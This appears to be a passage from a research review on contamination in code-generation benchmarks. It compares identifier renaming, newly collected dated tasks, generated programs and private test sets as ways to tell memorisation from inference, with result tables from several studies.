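| Model | Method alone | With its class and the methods it calls or that call it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 5.7% | 8.4% |
| OLMo 3.1-32B | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.9% | 16.4% |

Field names were the easiest to recover. When its prompt included other relevant parts of the project, DeepSeek restored 32.9% of them, compared with 10.4% of method names and 13.3% of class names. A class therefore gives a model more information than a single function does, so class-level renaming is easier to partly undo.

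Scores for similar meaning are much higher, at about 60 out of 100 for DeepSeek, but the baseline is also high. An older tool that restored no names exactly still scored 45, because even unrelated names resemble each other somewhat on this scale.

In a smaller test with 100 methods, the team also encrypted the strings or rearranged the control flow. Encrypting strings barely changed the similarity scores of Qwen and OLMo, while rearranging the control flow lowered them by about two points. Control flow may therefore be the more useful clue, but both models started so close to the older tool's score that their scores had little room to fall.

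### Inference or recall?

A correct name can come from understanding the code or from remembering it. Only the second is a sign of leakage.

The older tool, Anti-ProGuard, restores names only by comparing the instructions of a renamed program with a database of known programs and copying the names from any match. Its database held 1,684 Android apps, and it restored none of the names in the 51 projects, presumably because the database did not contain those projects. The language models restored some of the names, so they either inferred them or had been trained on the code.

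Inference is the better explanation for OLMo, because its training data ends in December 2024 and the 51 projects appeared on GitHub only from August 2025. Because its developers publish the data, Queyrut and colleagues could also search it for copies of individual methods. They found and removed about 200 for each renaming tool, which shows how much old code turns up in new projects. DeepSeek, however, came out after all the projects, so its higher score may reflect greater ability, prior exposure or both.

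*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* separates the two explanations by using new functions. Decompiling a C program without its original names gives labels such as `param_1` and `iVar1`. Muhammad Asjad, who ran the experiment, had Claude Sonnet 5 replace these labels with descriptive names and measured how similar the new names were to the originals. He used 25 textbook functions and 20 unpublished ones he wrote for the experiment, which no model could have memorised.

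The scale runs up to 1 for identical names, but acceptable synonyms score only about 0.43. He estimated a chance level by comparing the model's names with the original names from other functions:

| Functions | Claude Sonnet 5 | Chance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.367 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| New | 0.309 | 0.237 | 0.072 |

The model did clearly better than chance on functions it could not have seen, so it must have inferred some of the names. It beat chance by more on textbook functions, which is consistent with recall, but common functions also tend to have predictable names. A related comparison of the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

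Asjad then scrambled the labels so they no longer linked definitions with uses. The quality of the names hardly changed, with the average gain moving by 0.008 or less in both groups. Gemini 3.6 Flash showed no clear effect either. For a function that counts vowels, Claude suggested almost the same four names, including `vowel_count`, whether or not the labels were scrambled.

The models must have relied on what scrambling didn't change. Operations, constants and the structure of loops and branches survived, and a function that counts vowels still has to contain the vowels somewhere. The models may also have a strong prior about what short functions usually contain. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, and it could have missed small effects. It also provides little evidence of how much removing meaningful names hurts a model's performance, because the decompiled code had none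 before scrambling.

These results complicate the advice to search a model's answers for old names, because a model that writes `balance` in a renamed vending machine class may simply have chosen the obvious word. A name such as `SoldierZombie` is much stronger evidence of recall, since nothing in a program's logic would suggest it. Testers could also measure how often the same model restores original names in comparable unseen classes. If it restores 16% there and 30% in a suspect class, the extra 14 points might be due to recall.

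### Models trained to undo renaming

Developers can also train a model to connect renamed code with the original. For *ObscuraCoder*, Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025) created about 55 million pairs of original and renamed files in seven languages, including Python and Java. They replaced up to 90% of the names in a file with placeholders such as `CLASS_0`, `FUNC_0` and `VAR_0`. In about a quarter of the files, they also replaced the names of imported libraries, which stops the code from running but makes the model infer what each library does.

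They trained models to translate in both directions, from original to renamed code and back. For comparison, they trained ordinary models of the same size on the same amount of text, without the renamed code. For the largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters, the share of tasks solved was:

| Test | Ordinary training | With renamed pairs | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval with changed function names | 14.7% | 20.1% | 37% |
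| HumanEval with changed syntax | 26.2% | 36.0% | 37% |
| HumanEval with changed formatting | 34.7% | 45.3% | 31% |
| Code completion in five languages | 16.7% | 23.6% | 41% |

Paul and colleagues see the results on altered tasks as evidence that the model relies on more than surface features of the code. However, its relative gain on ordinary code completion was at least as large, so it seems to have become better at programming in general. It isn't clear that changed names hurt its performance less than before.

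Training a model to restore the original names in renamed code is a problem for renaming as a remedy, because it makes placeholder names familiar. If a leaked test program were among the training pairs, the model would have practised turning the renamed version back into the original. A small drop in its score after renaming could then mean either that it understood the code or that it had learned to recover the original. Testers usually don't know whether a commercial model had this kind of training.

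Even ordinary fine-tuning can link the two versions, as Yang and colleagues found with renamed Java code.

### Why a renamed benchmark leaks again

At best, renaming protects a benchmark until someone publishes the renamed version, because later models can then train on it. Asjad published his 20 new functions with his results and points out that this is irreversible, because the functions can no longer serve as unseen code for models trained afterwards.

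ClassEval-Obf has the same weakness because its new names never change. A model trained on the published version will see the same text in the test, and the new names can then cue memorized answers, as the old ones did. If the training data contains both the original and renamed classes, a model might also learn which new name replaced which old one.

*RustMizan* tries to avoid this by supplying a tool for altering its programs and telling researchers not to use the published set unaltered. SchrodingerRepo tries to avoid it by drawing new names for each run. New names are an effective defence against exact copies. Five random letters give 26⁵, or nearly 12 million, possible replacements for each name, so a class with a dozen names will practically never appear in the same form twice.

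But fresh names leave the rest of the code unchanged. If ten research teams each publish a copy of the login class with their own random names, a model trained on all ten is exposed to the same error message, library calls and constants each time. Because only the names vary, it may even learn to ignore them.

Renaming also leaves the expected outputs unchanged. The renamed `Folder` test still expects 60, and so will every future version. A model that recognises the numbers 60, 40 and 10 in the test could recall the answer without reading the class. For output prediction, testers can fix this with little effort by changing the inputs and running the program to get new answers, as Le and colleagues did in their check for old outputs. For code-writing tasks, new inputs don't help much, because a correct memorised solution will also pass the new tests.

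## New tasks as the alternative to renamed ones

Giving a leaked class's identifiers new random names leaves its logic, error messages and expected outputs in place. Replacing the class with a new one removes all of these. If the new class was written after a model's training cutoff, the model can't have memorised it from the training data. The tester can establish this from the date collection stopped, without knowing what the training data contained.

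New tasks also avoid the main objection to renaming. A new class keeps its informative names, so a lower score can't be due to losing them. People who use these models mostly want help with code that doesn't exist yet, so a score on new code is more relevant to them.

### Contest problems with dates

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), the source of the competition programs in Le and colleagues' study, contains 511 problems from contests that LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces held between May 2023 and May 2024. It records the date of each contest, and a model is tested only on problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff.

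The benchmark excludes problems that have images or several acceptable answers, and problems that require implementing a data structure. From AtCoder and CodeForces, it includes only the easier contests, because models at the time solved almost none of the harder problems. Each remaining problem has about 17 tests. Excluding data structure problems makes the benchmark less useful for judging class-level code, because those are the contest problems most likely to require a whole class.

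The dates also let researchers compare scores before and after a cutoff. DeepSeek's model did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, as did GPT-4o on those published after October 2023 and Codestral on those published after January 2024. GPT-4o's drop coincides with its stated cutoff, and the DeepSeek model's drop coincides with its release.

A single drop could mean only that the contests became harder. A second model with an earlier cutoff helps to separate that explanation from leakage. Suppose one model's cutoff is in August and another's is at the end of October, and a tester compares their scores on problems from September and October with their scores on problems from November and December. The August model falls from 40% to 35%. Both groups of problems appeared after its cutoff, so those 5 points estimate the change in difficulty. If the October model falls from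 50% to 33%, the other 12 points of its fall may be due to leakage. The three models in LiveCodeBench dropped at different times, which is difficult to explain by harder contests alone. But LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so one problem moves a monthly score by more than five points.

By 2026, LiveCodeBench had largely lost this advantage. According to systems-analysis.ru, in July 2026 the latest public release still ended with problems from April 2025, so a model with a later training cutoff could have trained on all 1,055 problems in the release. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* page ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first in September 2026 with 90.52%, and the next nine models were within three points of it. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the top. A single score on old problems can't rule out some help from memory, though the models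 may well be that good at contest problems.

### Issues from active projects

*SWE-rebench*, which supplied the newer tasks for Chen and colleagues' control, applies the same idea to software projects. To build it, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) started with about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to issues on GitHub. They kept the roughly 153,400 that resolved a single issue, added or changed tests, and met several other conditions.

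To get the projects to run, the team next had a language model read each project's files and write up to three sets of installation instructions, then revise them if they failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. The team then ran the tests before and after the official fix. They kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all such tests passed after it, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, and they chose 294 of them for the benchmark. They run every model themselves with the same simple agent and prompts.

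Automatic collection makes it harder to check quality. The team trained a model to predict whether each issue was clear enough to solve, and it agreed with human reviewers 79% of the time. But 329 of the 413 issues in that check had the same label, so always choosing that label would have been right 80% of the time. The model was only 67% accurate at predicting whether the tests were fair. A low score on fresh tasks may therefore partly reflect vague issues or faulty tests.

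SWE-rebench is still growing, unlike LiveCodeBench, and had 860 Python tasks in June 2026 (Andriushchenko, *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, 2026). In the February 2026 round of 57 new tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% and a version of GPT-5.2 came second with 64.4%, according to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* summary. AI Productivity notes that the leading models all score around 80% on SWE-bench Verified but are nearly six points apart on the new tasks, and suggests that some of them owe their SWE-bench Verified scores to training on the test.

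That is possible, but the figures don't establish it. With 57 tasks, a score of 65% has a standard error of about six points, so the gap between the models could be chance. The fall from 80% to 65% doesn't measure leakage either, because the new tasks may be harder. The organisers also removed an 80-step limit and some worked examples in that round, which makes it difficult to compare with earlier rounds.

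### Recent, curated and altered functions

*Concerned with Data Contamination?* (March 2024) provides the most direct comparison of new and altered code. The group that later built CodeCleaner tested eight models on recent functions, functions from curated benchmarks, and older functions it had altered.

The researchers sampled 384 Python functions from each year from 2018 to 2023, or 2,304 in all. The functions averaged 16 lines, and none came from inside a class. Each model had to write the last statement of a function, given the rest. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly, except in statements such as `print`, where the printed content could differ. The scores below are the percentages of correct completions, which the researchers call Pass@1 although they ran no tests.

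| Model | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Late 2023 | CoderEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 29.4 | 27.3 | 34.1 | 33.9 | 40.9 | 51.2 |
| StarChat | 38.5 | 32.6 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 48.7 | 48.8 |
| WizardCoder | 40.4 | 34.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 52.2 | 55.5 |
| CodeLlama | 38.5 | 33.6 | 38.0 | 43.2 | 52.2 | 53.0 |
| Phind | 44.3 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 46.4 | 60.9 | 56.1 |
| ChatGLM2 | 21.4 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 34.8 |
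| GPT-3.5 | 31.8 | 28.1 | 34.1 | 37.5 | 47.4 | 51.8 |
| GitHub Copilot | 53.4 | 44.8 | 50.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 57.9 |

All eight models did better on functions from late 2023, after their training cutoffs, than on functions from any year between 2018 and 2022. If memorization had raised the scores on older code, the opposite should have happened. The results for 2023 as a whole are more mixed than the study says, since only five of the eight models beat their 2021 scores.

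The researchers suspect that AI assistants made newer code more predictable, since code that a model wrote should be easy for similar models to predict. They cite GitHub's claim that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of code in languages such as Python, though that figure can only describe Copilot's own users. The 2023 functions were the most predictable of all for StarCoder, even though its training data ended in March 2022. Queyrut and colleagues found that copying by hand had a similar effect in new Java projects.

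But the researchers also changed how they collected the functions. Code up to March 2022 came from a general archive, while later code came from new GitHub projects with more than 50 stars, and popular projects may contain more conventional code. Chance may also explain some of the gains. The difference between two samples of 384 functions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and most of the gains since 2021 were between 2 and 6 points. All the models completed the same functions, so a slightly easier sample would have raised every score.

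Age doesn't have a consistent effect on difficulty either, so a tester can't apply a standard correction for newer code. In Li and colleagues' experiments, newer functions were harder for models to predict.

The models scored highest on the two curated benchmarks. The researchers conclude that curated and recent code may not be effective against leakage, but that conclusion assumes an effective remedy must lower scores. Models can score higher on a clean test if its tasks are easier, and the last lines of tidy benchmark functions are probably easy to predict. HumanEval was also old enough by then to have leaked into most of these models' training data.

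### Restructured and renamed functions

The researchers also altered the 2021 functions in five ways. The table shows how the eight models' scores changed in percentage points.

| Change | Range | Average | Functions tested (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert loops | +1.7 to +11.4 | +5.5 | 122 |
| Swap branches | −3.4 to +4.6 | +0.7 | 174 |
| Rename variables to synonyms | −1.4 to +3.7 | +0.4 | 275 |
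| Add catch-all parameters | −7.2 to 0 | −1.9 | 381 |
| Add a decorator | −15.9 to −1.9 | −7.6 | 384 |

Every model scored higher on code with converted loops, but this may reflect which functions were tested rather than any benefit from restructuring. CodeLlama's 41.8% on converted loops can't be a whole number of functions out of 384, but all eight loop scores fit a total of 122. The researchers say that they skipped functions to which a change didn't apply, so they seem to have compared scores on functions that contain loops with scores on all the 2021 functions. Many functions with loops build up a result and then return it, so their last line may be easy to guess even without the conversion.

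The study concludes that renaming, extra parameters and decorators have more effect than restructuring and may be more useful against leakage. The completion scores don't support this for renaming, since they hardly moved and on average rose slightly. The evidence comes from familiarity scores, where renaming and decorators had the largest effects, though even those were small. The renaming was also mild, since it only replaced variable names with synonyms.

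Exact matching should favour a model that has memorised a function, because the model can reproduce the last line character for character. A model that works out the line may write something equivalent and get no credit. The lack of an advantage on older code is therefore some evidence against widespread recall. But any model can guess a line like `return result`, and results on one missing line are weak evidence of whether a model could recall a whole class.

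The measure also responds to changes unrelated to memorization. CodeLlama and WizardCoder each lost more than 15 points when the researchers added a decorator, even though the function body stayed the same.

### Seen and unseen classes

*Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab, 2025), the source of the 25–34% scores on real-world code mentioned earlier, provides the best comparison for whole classes. It uses 200 Python classes from projects in CodeSearchNet, a 2019 collection that many developers have used for training, and 200 from projects created after 31 March 2025, later than the known training cutoffs of the seven models tested. Each model had to write each class from a skeleton with the method signatures and descriptions.

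The score was the average share of tests passed, so a class could earn partial credit. The table shows how many percentage points higher the model scored on seen classes than on unseen ones.

| Model | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | +4.6 | −4.3 to 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.1 | −9.5 to 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | −4.2 | −12.3 to 3.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.6 | −12.9 to 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | −6.1 | −14.4 to 2.8 |
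| GPT-4.1 | −6.3 | −14.0 to 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS | −9.1 | −17.5 to −0.5 |

Six of the seven models did slightly better on the unseen classes, though the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-OSS. Whether a class had been seen evidently mattered little, but the intervals are still consistent with a modest advantage on seen classes, of up to 14 points for Codestral and up to 2 to 8 points for most of the others.

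The models didn't see the rest of the project, which makes the result more telling. Many of their answers failed because they misused an object's fields or methods. A model that remembered the original class could have filled in some of those details from memory, but none gained a clear advantage that way.

The two groups may not have been equally hard, however. The unseen classes averaged 188 lines and the seen ones 74. Rahman and colleagues report that this difference is not statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with samples of 200. Longer classes should be harder, so the models should have done better on the seen classes because of length alone, but most models did not.

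The tests are another weakness. Rahman and colleagues generated them with Pynguin, a program that searches for inputs that run as much of the code as possible. The tests covered 93.2% of the branches on ClassEval but only 58.7% on the real-world classes, so a model could make mistakes in the untested branches without losing points.

Rahman and colleagues also warn that the classes labelled "seen" were only probably in the models' training data. CodeSearchNet stores single functions with their comments, so it would not have supplied a model with whole classes, although the model's training data may also have included them from GitHub. The result also can't be extended to a published benchmark such as ClassEval, because an ordinary class may appear online once, while people copy benchmark items into many places. Magar and Schwartz found that repeated copies in the training data made a model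 much more likely to exploit what it had memorised.

### Newly generated Java programs

Dong, Xu and colleagues combined new programs with altered old ones in *Unmasking the Type Inference Capabilities of LLMs for Java Code Snippets*. The model has to supply the missing import lines in a piece of Java code, for example by working out which library a type called `Logger` comes from.

The old benchmark, StatType-SO, has 267 programs and has been on GitHub since 2017. The researchers found all of them, with the answers, in StarCoder2's training data. They built the new benchmark, ThaliaType, by generating 300 programs from the same six libraries with a program generator. They then altered both sets by renaming identifiers to random words, splitting up expressions and adding meaningless comments.

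They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (here, the share of the required types that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Tool | Old | Old, altered | New | New, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 81.7 | 67.9 | 27.1 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0 | 51.1 | 24.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.9 | 73.8 | 36.4 | 31.4 |
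| GPT-4o-mini | 88.1 | 83.7 | 48.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 95.3 | 93.7 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| SnR | 93.4 | 93.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |

SnR is a conventional tool that works out types by logical rules. It lost only nine points on the new programs, so the programs contain most of the information needed to work out their types. The language models lost between 40 and 55 points, and Dong and colleagues see leakage as a likely reason.

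Much of the loss comes from the greater share of rare types in the new programs. In these programs, 37% of the types appear in fewer than 100 files on GitHub, compared with 2% in the old ones, and models do badly on rare types in both sets. GPT-4o's recall fell from 95.0% to 44.5%, but it would have been about 80% if the new programs had contained the same mix of common and rare types as the old ones. The same adjustment gives StarCoder2 a recall of 43%, compared with 81% on the old programs. The remaining gap is 15 points for GPT-4o and 38 for StarCoder2, the model with the known leak. This pattern fits leakage, though the generated programs are also odd in other ways.

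The alterations lowered the three open models' scores by 11 to 22 points on the old programs and by at most 5 on the newly generated ones. But the generated programs already had random names, such as `pantsuits` for a calendar system, so renaming replaced one meaningless word with another. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much losing informative names lowers a model's score on unseen code, which the case for renaming depends on.

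Dong and colleagues reply that renaming alone slightly raised GPT-4o's score on the old programs, so that model didn't need the names. This is a fair point about GPT-4o, but renaming alone lowered the open models' scores by 4 to 12 points. The study can't show how much of that drop came from disrupting the models' recall of memorized programs and how much came from removing the information in the names.

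### Supply, tests and expiry

A program generator can produce as many new tasks as a tester wants, but they don't resemble the code that people write. New code written by people is harder to obtain. Rahman and colleagues checked 91,048 new GitHub projects for size, activity, licence and quality, and only 1,735 (1.9%) passed, compared with 21.9% of older projects. Most new projects have had little time to attract users or develop good documentation.

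Good tests are even scarcer. For *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) considered more than 100 candidate projects from GitHub and 18 from earlier benchmarks, and kept 58 that they could run. They then had to check how much of the code the existing tests covered and add more tests. The benchmark includes 2,324 tasks for single functions but only 150 for whole files, which are the closest match to class-level code. ClassEval's developers avoided the problem by writing everything themselves, which took about five hours per class.

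New tasks protect against leakage only until models train on them. The unseen half of Rahman and colleagues' benchmark was new to seven models from 2024 and 2025, but a model trained in 2026 may have read all of it. SWE-bench-Live (2025), another collection of dated GitHub issues, planned monthly updates for this reason. Replacing the tasks restores the protection but makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, unless someone runs both on the new set. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* recommends SWE-bench Pro for the time being, though later models may train on any public replacement too.

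Cutoff dates can also be misleading. Developers may keep training a model on newer material after the stated date, or train it on the answers of another model that was trained on the tasks. Rahman and colleagues could not find a cutoff date for Codestral and had to rely on its release date.

### Private tests

A tester can slow this ageing by never publishing the tasks. Crawlers can't collect a private class, so it can remain useful for several generations of models, and the tester doesn't have to trust developers' stated cutoff dates. Private tasks also allow a fair comparison between old and new models, because the tester can run both on the same tasks.

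Keeping tasks secret also creates problems. Outsiders can't check them for unclear descriptions or incorrect tests, which automatically collected tasks often have. Testing a commercial model requires sending the task descriptions to the company that runs it. The company doesn't receive the tests or reference solutions, but it could keep the descriptions and write its own solutions. Even a private class can be an ordinary login or booking system, similar to many in the model's training data.

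The four options compare as follows:

| Tasks | Cost | What they remove | What they leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | Low, once a tool works | Matching names and long stretches of copied text | Logic, constants, strings and expected outputs; a possible loss of useful information |
| Newly written | High, about five hours per class for ClassEval | Copies of the task and its solution, until publication | Familiar problems and solutions |
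| Newly collected | Moderate to high, with regular updates | Copies made before the cutoff | Reused and AI-written code, changes in difficulty, weak tests |
| Private | High, plus the cost of running every test | Leaks through public copies | Familiar problems, exposure to the model's provider, no outside checks |
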